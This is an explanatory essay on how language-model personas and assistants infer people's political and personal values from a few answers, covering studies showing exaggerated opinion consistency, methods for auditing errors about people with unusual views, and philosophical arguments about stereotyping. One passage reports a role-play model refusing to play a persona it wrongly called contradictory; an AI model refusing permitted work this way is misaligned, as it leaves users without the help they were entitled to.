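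Researchers tested whether GPT-5-mini depends on a few facts by removing the three most influential ones for each question from 1,000 personas, either deleting them or replacing their values with "not recorded". The variation that the persona accounted for fell by about half, from 0.427 to 0.230 or 0.219. That is close to the 0.192 for people with the full set of facts, so reliance on a few facts probably causes much of the exaggeration.

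Removing them made the personas less like caricatures, but it didn't make their answers more realistic. The total variation in the answers was already only 61% of the variation among people, and it fell to about 42%. The share of answers that went to the most popular option rose from 45% to 55%.

Removing influential facts also made the model rely on others instead. In an earlier version of the experiment, Suchecki and Florès removed only the most influential fact, and the one ranked second took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. On the two questions about immigration, the persona explained more variation after they removed the top three facts, and openness to new experiences became the best predictor. A system given less information about Joan's values might therefore predict her view on immigration with more confidence, based on something even less relevant.

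Similarity of meaning can't be the whole explanation. Ma and Powell found that GPT-4o tended to rank links too high when two statements were similar in meaning but people's answers to them were only weakly related, and too low when the statements differed in meaning but the answers were strongly related. Part of that pattern would appear with any imperfect estimate, and they found similarity had only a modest effect overall. Bang and colleagues' personas included only demographics, party and ideology, with no values, and still produced strong links between unrelated issues.

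A second explanation is that training narrows a model's output. After learning from large amounts of text, most models go through further training that rewards the answers people prefer. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that this further training makes output much less varied, and a 2026 study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, which found that models without it came closer to the real distribution of answers in a Pew survey panel.

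Narrower output would explain why a persona gives nearly the same answer every time, and why members of a party differ too little. It explains the other results less well. Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 European questions, and Qwen's answers were noisier than people's but still too closely linked to each other. A more direct test, which Suchecki and Florès recommend, would compare constraint in the same model before and after the further training.

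The remaining explanation is the text that models learn from. A newspaper article about conservatives will describe what conservatives tend to think, and is unlikely to say much about the many who disagree on one issue or another. Politicians and commentators also write far more about politics than ordinary citizens do, and their opinions are more consistent. A model trained on such text would learn which opinions usually go together better than it would learn how often people hold some of them without the others.

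This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by changing the text a model was trained on. The strongest hint is that the models made almost everyone politically engaged. 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of people. About 20% of people were not interested at all, compared with 0.1% of the personas. Since engaged people have more consistent opinions, a model that gives everyone the outlook of an engaged person will exaggerate how consistent people's opinions are. But the further training could also have produced this result, because an interest in politics may sound like the better answer.

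Political writing can't explain why models' answers are also too consistent on other subjects. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 language models on their survey of Lithuanian employees. The models usually got the direction of the relationships right, but their answers were too coherent and varied too little. The researchers also examined seven indirect links, in which one attitude would affect another through a third. They had found none of these links among the employees, but four were significant in the models' answers. Telling the models to avoid the bias, or showing them real employees' complete answers as examples, didn't solve the problem.

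Bang and colleagues found something similar with political opinions when they reminded the models that real people often hold mixed views that don't follow a party line. Correlations between unrelated issues fell by about 15% at most, and members of the same party became even more alike. Reminding the models that people vary is evidently not enough, because the reminder contains no information about how a particular person differs.

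### Would a person's own answers help?

Most of this evidence comes from personas built from demographics, often with a party label. An assistant that starts from Joan's own answers might do better, especially if it doesn't know her party.

One of Bang and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the label matters. They had each model write 400 life stories without specifying a party or any demographics, and matched each story to the survey respondent it fitted best. When the models answered using these stories as personas, their opinions on unrelated issues were less closely linked than people's, at about two thirds of the human level in the survey about climate and taxes. The models' answers were also much noisier than people's, which accounts for most of the shortfall. Still, not every kind of persona leads language models to give overly consistent opinions.

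However, a life story isn't automatically a safe choice, because a model can exaggerate while writing it. *A Tale of Two Identities* compares 1,512 personas written by three language models with descriptions by real people, and finds that the models overemphasised race. If an assistant summarises someone's answers in a written value profile, it could caricature them before it has predicted anything.

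The little evidence on people's own answers is mixed. *Beyond Demographics* (2024) gave language models one of a person's opinions and compared the opinions they then expressed with human data on 64 topics. Adding that opinion brought the models' answers much closer to people's than adding demographics did, but only on related topics. Suchecki and Florès describe an analysis by Florès of the Twin-2K-500 digital twins. Although each twin was based on a long record of a real person, a few facts predicted the twins' answers better than they predicted the real people's.

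The European personas are probably the closest to a value profile, since two thirds of their facts were people's own answers about their values. These answers were also the main source of the excess. The models' answers contained more than four times as much variation that depended on the person's values as people's answers did. For GPT-5-mini, the variation that depended on country and circumstances was close to the human level.

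None of these studies measured constraint in full profiles that a current model inferred from a few of a person's political opinions, so the size of the excess in that case is unknown. But the European results give little reason to expect it to disappear. If Joan told an assistant that following rules matters to her, it might well conclude that she thinks obedience is the most important thing a child can learn, even though the first answer is a much weaker predictor of the second among real people.

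## Who is misjudged most, and how can that be measured?

If a model infers Joan's values mainly from her type, it will be less accurate for her than for people who fit their type. A single accuracy figure for all users doesn't show this difference. Suppose a system predicts 80% of answers correctly for 90% of users and 45% for the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 45% = 76.5%. An update that raised the majority's accuracy to 82% and cut the minority's to 30% would raise overall accuracy to 76.8%.

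A real streaming service had a similar problem. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) compares user profiles produced by a language model with simpler aggregate profiles. Across all users, two versions of the language model method were 31% and 22% worse than the aggregate profiles at getting relevant titles into the top ten recommendations. Among "explorers", a minority with less habitual viewing, they were 19% and 14% better. Choosing a method by the overall result alone would therefore have given explorers worse recommendations.

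### Scoring how unusual a person is

To find out whether a system makes more errors about unusual people, an auditor needs people who have already answered a long questionnaire. The auditor divides the questions into three sets. The system receives each person's answers to the first set, as it would from a new user. The auditor uses the answers to the second set to score how unusual each person is, and the answers to the third to check the system's guesses.

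The score requires a population model, which gives the probability of any combination of answers. One option is a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces how often people choose each answer and how strongly each pair of answers is linked. The auditor should fit it to answers from people outside the audit, because a model fitted to Joan's own answers would make her combination look more common than it is. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did this when they used a copula as a benchmark for language models. They fitted it to answers from 163 employees and then generated answers for 100 others.

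A person's answers can be improbable because each one is rare, or because they rarely occur together. Joan's are of the second kind. To measure that, the auditor can compare how common her combination would be if the answers were unrelated with how common it really is:

unusualness = log₂ [ p(a₁) × p(a₂) × … / p(a₁, a₂, …) ].

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are her answers. A score of 0 means the combination is as common as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means it is half as common as that. In the invented population with a traditional and a secular type, 35% attend church weekly, 50% oppose abortion and 45% want more immigration. If these were unrelated, 7.9% of people would share all three of Joan's answers. Only 5.8% do, so her score is about 0.45. A churchgoer who opposes abortion and doesn't want more immigration scores about −1.2, because that combination is more than twice as common as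 expected by chance.

The auditor then sorts people by their scores, perhaps into fifths, and compares the system's error in each group. The auditor also needs to compare calibration across the groups. A system is calibrated if its guesses are right as often as it predicts, so that 80% of the guesses it gives an 80% chance of being right are right. A system can be calibrated on average but not for a minority of users. If those guesses are right 85% of the time for nine users in ten and 35% of the time for the rest, the overall figure is still 80%.

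Some of this overconfidence is unavoidable. Joan's known answers, about church and abortion, go together, and the system hasn't seen her unusual views. Even a perfect system would be too confident about people like her, because it couldn't tell them apart from other churchgoers. But it would be calibrated for people whose known answers were already an odd combination, so the auditor should also score how unusual the known answers are. Giving the same known answers to a simple statistical model would also help show how much of the error is avoidable.

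Checking one trait at a time can miss errors that affect only people with a particular combination of traits. Imagine 100 users, of whom 40 only attend church, 40 only belong to a union, 10 do both and 10 do neither. Suppose the system is 80% accurate for each of the two large groups and 50% accurate for each of the two small ones. Its accuracy is then 74% for churchgoers, non-churchgoers, union members and non-members alike, so those four figures don't show that it does badly for Joan's group.

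Checking every intersection of traits soon becomes impractical. Five traits with three levels each make 243 groups, so a survey of 2,000 people would average about eight people per group. An auditor can check a few intersections chosen in advance and use the unusualness score for the rest, since it puts all rare combinations on one scale.

### The circularity trap

If the auditor uses the same answers to label people atypical and to test the system's predictions, the audit can find higher error for atypical people even when they don't differ from the rest in any lasting way. Suppose 1,000 people each answer a question at random, with a 70% chance of "yes", and the system guesses "yes" for everyone. About 300 people answer "no". If the auditor labels them atypical, the system is 0% accurate for atypical people and 100% accurate for the rest. But if those 300 answered again, about 210 would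 say "yes", the same proportion as in the other group.

Keeping the second and third sets of questions separate avoids this, as long as the questions in one set aren't near-duplicates of those in the other. If Joan's wish for more immigration counts towards her score, an error about her view on deportation is weak evidence that the system misjudges unusual people in general, because the two questions partly measure the same opinion.

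Suchecki and Florès found that Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people who shared a persona's traits, but only 0.28 with the answers of the person behind the persona. Any system that predicts averages will make its largest errors about the people furthest from them, so this gap is not enough to conclude that the model is biased against those people.

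*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong et al., 2026) tested whether language models could predict Americans' survey answers from a short backstory. It classified a case as incongruous if the person's real answer was unlikely for that backstory, which is circular because the classification depends on the answer being predicted. On this definition, 61% of cases were incongruous. Without the paper's new training method, three small open models were 28.5% to 29.3% accurate on congruous cases and 26.8% to 28.4% on incongruous ones. With it, the best model reached 40.6% and 38.2%.

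Those gaps are surprisingly small. A system that always gave the most likely answer would do very well on the congruous cases and get almost all the incongruous ones wrong. The models evidently weren't doing that, and their low accuracy on both kinds of case suggests they were bad at predicting even typical answers. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a more accurate system would misjudge unusual people.

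*Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) identifies niche users by the quality of the recommendations they receive. This is reasonable if the aim is to improve recommendations for whoever gets bad ones, but it can't show that unusual taste causes bad recommendations. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting users according to how many popular and niche films they have already watched, without using the test data.

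### Unusual views and unreliable answers

Even with separate questions, careless answers can make the system appear to misjudge unusual people's views more than it does. Someone who answers carelessly will give odd combinations of answers in the second set and unpredictable answers in the third. The auditor can check for this by asking the third set twice, a few weeks apart.

When a guess is scored against one answer, its squared error is on average the squared error against the person's stable view plus the variance of the noise in the answer. Half the average squared difference between a person's two answers to the same question estimates that variance, if the noise is independent each time and the person hasn't changed their mind. Subtracting that estimate from the measured error leaves the squared error against stable views. The invented figures below show how much this correction can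 matter.

| | Ordinary people | Unusual people who answer inconsistently | Unusual people with steady views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the guesses | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Squared difference between two answers | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Noise | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Error on stable views | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The system's total error is the same for both kinds of unusual people. Nearly all the extra error is noise for those who answer inconsistently, but for those with steady views, the system's error about their opinions is twice as large as it is for ordinary people. Real data could easily contain both groups, since Freeder and colleagues found that people who depart from their party's position often have unstable views.

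When researchers can't ask people twice, they can check whether answers are stable by splitting a set of similar questions in half and comparing the halves. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) does this for 30 visual choices. Some participants picked one kind of option in 23% of trials, and others picked it every time. The reliability calculated from the two halves was 0.88, so these differences were stable. Personas based on the same people differed from one another 8 to 20 times less, or not at all. The models were therefore wrong about stable differences, but the facts in the personas didn't predict who would pick that option more often, so no other system could have predicted the differences from those facts either.

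### Which groups do digital twins fit best?

No published study has all the parts of this audit, but several have compared accuracy between groups. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (2025), another report on their 19 studies, Peng, Gui and colleagues calculated how accurate each participant's digital twin was across all the outcomes. They then trained a statistical model to predict that accuracy from the participant's answers to 14 demographic questions, and varied each trait while holding the others constant. Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

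The demographic answers came from an earlier survey, so this comparison isn't circular. Peng and colleagues suggest that the differences may arise because the language model's training data represents some groups better than others. Another possible cause is that twins' answers vary too little, which makes twins more accurate for people who answer near the middle of a scale. If political moderates tend to answer that way, their twins will look more accurate even if the model has no more information about moderates than about other people.

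The results for education and income could partly reflect noise. More educated people may answer more consistently, as Lauderdale and colleagues found for people who know more about politics. Peng and colleagues compare the twins' overall accuracy of about 75% with the average of 81.7% for people repeating their own answers. To rule out noise, they would need the figure for repeated answers in each education and income group.

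Moderates in this study are also self-described, and Joan might well describe herself that way, since her views don't fit either side. Better accuracy for moderates therefore doesn't imply better accuracy for people with ordinary combinations of views, or worse accuracy for people like Joan.

Which demographic group a model misjudges most can depend on whether researchers measure how varied its free-text answers are or how closely its opinions match those of real people. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five language models and found that their self-descriptions were significantly less varied when they answered as nonbinary people, and among the most varied when they answered as men. But the models' opinions were closest to those of real people for Black personas and furthest off for white ones.

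AI systems may represent people with minority values less accurately than people from demographic minorities. *Beyond words* (Chulvi, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could express human needs and values when it answered questionnaires as people in a wide range of personal and social positions. The model applied consistent assumptions about how each kind of person would respond, even on a newly developed questionnaire. According to Symanto's summary of the study, also titled *Beyond Words*, the model answered as 7,290 personas and systematically under-represented minority worldviews and values that favour social change. The personas weren't matched to real individuals, so the study can't show how often the model would be wrong about someone who holds those values.

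### When a persona contradicts the stereotype

A model can also misrepresent someone even when it has been told about their unusual opinion. Liu, Diab and Fried tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) with "incongruous personas", in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. Such people are common. In a Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

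The researchers took 60 opinions from Pew surveys and made two personas from each by pairing it with opposite labels, such as "liberal" and "conservative". One label made the opinion more likely, and the other made it less likely. Seven language models then wrote statements from each persona's point of view, and GPT-4 judged which side of the issue each statement supported. The table gives the share of statements that supported the persona's opinion, averaged over the models.

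| Topic | No label | Label that fits the opinion | Label that clashes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The gap between the last two columns averages 9.7 percentage points. Each opinion appeared with both labels, so differences in how hard the opinions are to argue for can't explain the gap. A label that fitted the opinion made little difference compared with no label, but a clashing political label lowered the share by about 16 points. The models sometimes wrote in favour of the stereotypical view even though the prompt stated the opposite one.

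These models are now very old. The strongest of them, GPT-3.5-Turbo, had no gap on gender and almost none on race, but its score on politics fell from 100% to 83.5%. Current models follow instructions much better and might rarely get a stated opinion backwards. But the experiment shows a kind of error that an audit would miss if it checked only a model's guesses about people. If Joan's profile correctly recorded that she wants more immigration, a model with this fault could still draft a letter arguing for less.

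More recent models can fail by refusing to play the person. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used personas with 26 traits and deliberately kept unusual combinations. One role-play model, HER-32B, declined to introduce itself as an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, saying the profile was contradictory. The paper points out that neurotic, disagreeable accountants exist. It reports the refusal as an example and gives no rate, so such refusals may be rare. The researchers themselves removed 856 of their 2,000 original profiles because they were incomplete or inconsistent. Auditors who start from real people don't have to decide which combinations are possible.

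The same study had eight models answer a personality questionnaire as simulated personas and compared their answers with those of 2,058 Americans. Most of the simulated populations formed a few clusters near the centre of the human range, with nobody at the extremes. Adding more personas did little to fix this. Because the personas weren't based on those Americans, the comparison is evidence about the range of people the models can imitate, not about errors on particular individuals.

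### People with no close match

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure of whether a simulated population leaves some real people without a close match. They treat a person's answers to 100 survey questions as a point, and the average difference between two people's answers as the distance between them. For each real person, they find the nearest simulated one. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how far away the nearest match is for people who are hard to match. The respondent coverage gap divides this by the same figure for real people:

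coverage gap = d₉₅(person to nearest simulated person) / d₉₅(person to nearest other real person).

The division matters because people with unusual views are far from everyone, including other real people. A gap of 1 means the simulated population covers people as well as another human sample of the same size would. As a check, Kumagae and Kaneko replaced the simulated people with real ones and got 1.00 on both American surveys they used.

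Six language models answered as personas with up to eight traits, which on the election survey could include party and ideology. The study compared the models with three statistical methods. The first drew each answer independently, using only how often people chose each option. The second sorted people into two types and drew answers independently within each type. The third was a Gaussian copula.

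| Source of the simulated people | Coverage gap, values survey | Coverage gap, election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Two types | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six models matched people less closely than independent draws did. Independent draws ignore every link between opinions, so they produce many odd combinations, including many that real people don't hold. The comparison somewhat favours the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same respondents the methods were meant to cover. But even with their answers corrected to match the human frequencies on every question, the language models still did worse than the copula and the two-type method, scoring 1.13 to 1.15 on the values survey and 1.18 to 1.23 on the election survey.

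Kumagae and Kaneko also measured how far each simulated person was from the nearest real one, which let them distinguish two ways the models failed. The first was flattening, in which profiles from Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma-4-12B stayed unusually close to some real people and left others unrepresented. The second appeared on the election survey, where GPT-5.4-nano and two other models produced combinations of answers unlike any real person's. Either failure could serve someone like Joan badly, because the first kind of model would leave her out and the second would produce unusual profiles that didn't resemble hers.

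Simulating more people reduced the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the gap on the values survey was 1.00 for independent draws and still 1.09 to 1.13 for three open models. Every model had a smaller gap on both surveys when it was shown all the answers it had already given for a persona, rather than at most three. More capable models usually did better too, but no model matched the copula in any setting.

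This is the best evidence that language models miss people with unusual combinations of answers, but it concerns populations. The personas contained no real person's opinions beyond party and ideology, and the measure doesn't test whether a simulated person's answers match the right individual's. Kumagae and Kaneko also left out the rarest combinations of traits, using only those shared by at least 100 respondents.

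### What happens to people with unusual tastes

Recommender systems have inferred people's preferences from partial records for decades, and researchers have measured how well these systems serve people with unusual tastes. Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, summarises work on music, films and anime. For each domain, he divided 3,000 users into three equal groups by how much they favoured popular items, then tested two standard methods of predicting their ratings or listening.

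In all six tests, predictions were least accurate for the group least interested in popular items, with error between 3% and 11% higher than for the group most interested in them. For films rated from 1 to 5, one method's predictions were off by an average of 0.80 points for the least interested group and 0.72 for the most interested. For music, however, both methods were most accurate for the middle group, so error didn't always rise steadily as taste became more unusual.

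The errors also tended to make recommendations more mainstream than users' own tastes. With the same method, the films recommended to users with the least popular tastes were on average 64% more popular than those in their own histories. For users with the most popular tastes, the figure was 20%. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that a common method recommended only popular films, even to the users who liked them least.

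The usual explanation is that these systems predict a person's taste from the tastes of similar users. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* argues that large mainstream groups dominate these predictions, so a person with unusual tastes gets predictions based on users who aren't much like them. Joan's assistant guessed her view on immigration in much the same way.

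The comparison has limits. *Leave No User Behind* (2021) distinguishes a bias towards popular items from a bias towards mainstream people, and notes that the first doesn't show how well a system serves different groups of users. Kowald grouped users by item popularity. Someone who likes obscure films may have predictable taste, whereas Joan's opinions are each fairly common and only the combination is unusual. But Kowald's users had more than 200 ratings each on average, and an assistant that knows only two answers has much less chance of noticing that someone is unusual.

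### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how a language model's error varies with the unusualness of a person's answers when the model has only a few of them, as an assistant does after a short sign-up questionnaire. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) comes close in one respect, because it varies the share of known answers. Raising that share from 20% to 50% improved agreement with people's real answers on both of its datasets. Raising it further to 80% made a significant difference only for Gemini 3.7 Flash on one dataset. On that dataset, with 20% known, the models did little better than simple methods that use only the similarity in meaning between questions. These are overall figures, so they don't show whether people with unusual combinations of answers gained more or less than everyone else from the extra answers.

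Existing data would support at least a rough version of the audit. Ma and Powell's 376 participants each rated 64 statements, enough to use a few as known answers, a separate set to score how unusual each person is, and a third set to test the predictions. The most unusual tenth would contain only about 38 people, which should be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 80% and 45%, but probably not a gap of a few points or one confined to people like Joan. Separating noise from stable views would also require a second round of answers. Twin-2K-500 has one for 49 questions, but only ten of those ask about support for policies.

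## When does guessing someone's values wrong that person?

The wrong entry about immigration in Joan's profile would do her no harm if nobody ever consulted the profile, though some philosophers think it could still wrong her. Once an assistant uses the profile, the entry can harm her in several ways.

### What a wrong guess costs

The most direct harm is a decision based on a view Joan doesn't hold. She asks the assistant for a letter about an immigration bill, skims the draft and sends it, and her senator's office wrongly counts her as a supporter of tighter limits. If she lets the assistant send letters by itself, she may never see this one. She could write again to correct the letter, but she couldn't take back a vote cast after reading a slanted summary of a ballot measure.

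Advice can also harm Joan by leaving things out. Suppose she has $200 to give away and asks for five charities. Working from her profile, the assistant suggests a pregnancy centre, a church restoration fund and three others she has nothing against. It leaves out a group that settles refugees near her parish and a campaign against the death penalty, both of which she would have preferred. She can't spot these omissions by reading the list, the way she could spot a mistake in a letter.

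Correcting the profile takes work. Even if only five of the system's 20 guesses are wrong, Joan has to read all 20 to find them. She may have to do it again when she changes assistants, or when the system revises its guesses after something she says. People with unusual combinations of views probably get more wrong guesses, so they would have more to correct.

The last harm occurs when a party, company or public body adds up many profiles to find out what the public wants. In the invented population with a traditional and a secular type, 275 of every 1,000 people attend church weekly and oppose abortion, and 58 of those 275 also want more immigration, as Joan does. A system given only the answers about church and abortion records all 275 as not wanting more. It is right about 217 of them, or 79%, but its profiles include nobody with Joan's combination of views. The overall total barely shows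 this error. If the system records "no" wherever the odds are even, its profiles show 425 people who want more immigration, compared with a true number of 450.

The individual errors can be much smaller than that. Suppose people rate how much immigration they want from 1 to 5, and the system records a 3 for each of the 58 people when they would all have answered 4. That one-point error might hardly change anyone's letter. But a party that looks for voters who oppose abortion and answer 4 or 5 on immigration will find none of them, and may decide that a candidate with both positions has no supporters. Adding more profiles doesn't help, because these errors all move people towards their type, whereas random errors would partly cancel out in a large total. If Joan corrects her profile, the count only rises from zero to one.

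Random draws, as in multiple imputation, would bring the count back to about 58, but mostly by assigning the combination to the wrong people. Those people could then get letters they disagree with.

### The claim to be treated as an individual

Joan might object to a guess even if the letter came out right, because the assistant lumped her in with other people. Philosophers usually discuss this complaint as a claim to be treated as an individual, and they disagree about what such treatment requires.

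Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's version is about evidence. In his definition, which Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, quotes and criticises, you treat someone as an individual if you take into account all the relevant information that is reasonably available to you, whether or not it is statistical. Applied to Joan's letter, the argument goes like this:

1. We ought to treat people as individuals.
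2. To do that, we must use all the relevant information that is reasonably available.
3. Joan's opinion on immigration is relevant to a letter about immigration, and the assistant could learn it by asking one question.
4. An assistant that guesses instead therefore fails to treat her as an individual.

It makes no difference here whether the guess comes from Joan's race or from her answers about church and abortion, since her actual opinion is better evidence than either. Whether the assistant should ask for it depends on how much of her time that would take. Answering one question before a letter to a senator takes Joan a few seconds. Answering questions about every issue that might affect which news stories she wants to read could take an hour, so guessing there may be fine. Under this definition, the assistant also shouldn't ignore statistics. If it can't reach Joan and has to choose something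 for her, it should use whatever her known answers suggest.

Beeghly objects that the definition excuses ignorance too easily. In one example, a man raised in a closed sect rides past gay protesters and thinks something vile about them. The less he could have known about gay people, the more easily he satisfies the definition. A developer could use a similar excuse for an assistant that cannot ask questions.

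Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, separates careful, case-by-case decisions from respect. A law that tests every dog for safety, instead of banning whole breeds, considers dogs individually, but that isn't the kind of respect people have in mind when they ask to be treated as individuals. Eidelson bases that demand on autonomy, a person's capacity to shape her own life:

1. Autonomy is what makes people individuals in a morally important sense.
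2. To respect something is to treat it in keeping with its value, so to respect people as individuals is to treat them as autonomous.
3. When we judge someone, we must therefore give reasonable weight to any available evidence of the choices through which she has shaped her life.
4. When we predict what she will choose, we must leave room for her to choose differently.

Eidelson compares ignoring a person's choices to judging a work of art without considering anything the artist did to the materials. Eidelson doesn't rule out using statistics and allows "suitably humble predictions".

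On this account, a guess from Joan's answers starts out better than a guess from her race, because she chose to go to Mass every week. But the system uses that choice only to assign her to a type, and ignores her reasons. Suppose Joan opposes both abortion and executions because she thinks the state should never permit killing. The system infers from her answer about abortion that she supports the death penalty, even though her reason for that answer is also her reason for opposing executions.

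In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen suggest telling acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones by asking whether the correlation behind them has a plausible explanation in the person's own agency, meaning her beliefs, desires and intentions. A father in an emergency room who grabs the first person in a white coat relies on a stereotype, but a doctor's work explains both the coat and the willingness to help a sick child. A college admissions officer who infers a risk of crime from an applicant's name and supposed race has no such explanation to rely on.

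By this test, an assistant could reasonably infer from Joan's churchgoing that she wants Sunday mornings kept free. Its guess about immigration is more doubtful. Some people may oppose abortion and immigration for connected reasons, but according to Converse, many people learn positions in packages, so a correlation between the two positions doesn't show whether Joan has any reason that connects them.

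### Is a type made of answers a stereotype?

Beeghly defines stereotyping as judging someone by real or apparent group membership, and leaves open whether doing so is wrong. The definition probably applies to Joan, even though the people in her "type" have never met, don't know they belong to it, and may have nothing in common except similar numbers in a model. The reasoning still has the usual form: people of this type want less immigration, and Joan is of this type, so she probably wants less too. Using Joan's own answers to find the group doesn't make this reasoning any more personal.

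Beeghly also notes that stereotypes are usually generic statements, such as "doctors wear white coats", which don't specify "all" or "most". The linguist Ariel Cohen distinguishes generics that are true if at least half of a group has a trait from those that are true if the trait is merely more common inside the group than outside it. "Conservatives own guns" could be true in the weaker sense even if most conservatives don't own one. A system that relies on the weaker sense to conclude that Joan probably owns a gun has made a mistake, even if its statistics are correct.

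However, stereotyping isn't always wrong. Beeghly gives the example of a lost five-year-old in a grocery store who assumes that an adult in a uniform works there and will help her. The child is judging a stranger by apparent group membership, but she doesn't wrong anyone.

Beeghly thinks that refusing to revise a judgement about someone later is only part of what wrongs them. In 1965, staff at a lunch counter in Philadelphia refused to serve people who looked gay. The staff would have wronged these customers that day even if they had been willing to change their minds after getting to know them.

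Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, discusses the 2025 book *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, in which Beeghly concludes that no single objection explains every wrongful case. Prejudice, harm, disrespect and inequality often occur together, but none of them is always present. Puddifoot objects that this gives people no way to settle a dispute about a particular case. This is a real difficulty for Joan, because on Beeghly's view, neither the accuracy of a guess nor the fact that it was a stereotype is enough to settle whether it wronged her.

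### Can a belief wrong someone even if it is true?

Basu, in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, argues that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, even if the belief is true and they never find out. The argument relies heavily on examples:

1. People resent some beliefs about them and expect an apology for the belief itself. A recovering alcoholic comes home smelling of wine that someone else spilled, for instance, and his partner concludes that he has been drinking.
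2. Resentment is often a sign that someone has failed to meet a moral demand.
3. The failure can't consist only of believing something false or doing harm. A racist hermit finds a photo of a stranger called Sanjeev and decides that he smells of curry. Sanjeev has just made curry, so the belief is true, and he will never learn of it, but the hermit still seems to wrong him.
4. What these cases have in common is that the believer treats a person as an object to be explained and predicted.
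5. Relating to someone in this way can therefore wrong them, whatever the consequences.

Of Basu's examples, Sherlock Holmes's inferences about Watson are the closest to a completed value profile. In a scene from a 1985 film, Holmes infers from a callus that Watson writes a lot, and from a custard stain and Watson's shape that he is fond of custard tarts. Holmes works from traces of Watson's own life, as the assistant works from Joan's own answers, and he gets almost everything right. Basu thinks people resent such inferences because Holmes studies them as objects.

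The scene is weaker evidence than it might seem, though, because Watson may be objecting to what Holmes said rather than to what he inferred. Watson is impressed at first, and calls Holmes rude only after the remark about his shape. Joan also answered the assistant's questions partly because she wanted it to make some predictions about her. Basu accepts that predicting what people want can be a way of caring for them, and that they sometimes invite it. But Joan may have invited the assistant to learn which charities she likes without inviting it to work out her position on executions.

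Basu's argument is about believers who could relate to Joan as a person and fail to do so. It isn't clear that a language model can relate to her in this way, and perhaps no employee of the company ever forms a belief about her.

In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre deny that a belief can itself wrong anyone. They think the wrong lies in something related to the belief, such as failing to look for more evidence or to hear the person's explanation first. This account is easier to apply to an AI system because it doesn't depend on whether the system believes anything. In Joan's case, the company chose to let its assistant guess her view when it could have asked her.

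In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) argue that an apology for not investigating seems insincere if the person apologising still holds the belief. Their point also applies to software. If the company apologised to Joan for not asking about immigration but left the guess in her profile, she would have good reason to be dissatisfied.

### Tentative guesses and recorded facts

A system might try to avoid the problem by recording only that Joan probably opposes more immigration. Enoch and Spectre doubt that hedging makes much difference. They imagine that the recovering alcoholic's partner goes from 10% to 80% confident that he has been drinking, without quite believing it. He would still be hurt, for much the same reason.

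Philosophers call wronging someone through a belief *doxastic wronging*. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) defends the idea that beliefs can wrong people by distinguishing beliefs from degrees of confidence. Forming a belief closes an inquiry, while becoming more confident leaves it open. On this view, only the belief in itself can wrong someone.

Software can make the same distinction without having beliefs. If Joan's profile contains "doesn't want more immigration: 79% likely, guessed from two answers", there is still a reason to ask her. But if it contains only "doesn't want more immigration", in the same format as her real answer about abortion, any program that reads it later can't distinguish the guess from an answer she gave, and nobody asks her because the question looks settled.

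Beeghly finds it hard to fault an unspoken expectation that is tentative and open to new evidence. A tentative guess should change what the system does, for example by making it check with Joan before it writes to her senator. Storing a percentage isn't enough. VISTA estimates its own uncertainty but then answers from its best estimate alone. If a system sends the letter without checking, a wrong guess misrepresents Joan just as badly when the system is 79% confident as when it is certain.

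### The case for guessing

None of this rules out guessing. All judgements of other people involve some generalising, and Beeghly quotes several philosophers, including Frederick Schauer and Richard Arneson, who doubt that this is wrong. *Differences That Make a Difference* describes profiling as a universal feature of human cognition that long predates computers. Even if Joan says she wants more immigration, the assistant has to rely on what people usually mean by that to infer what she would say about a particular visa programme. A friend helping her with the letter would do the same. This is a good defence of guessing in general, but not of guessing something the assistant could easily have asked her.

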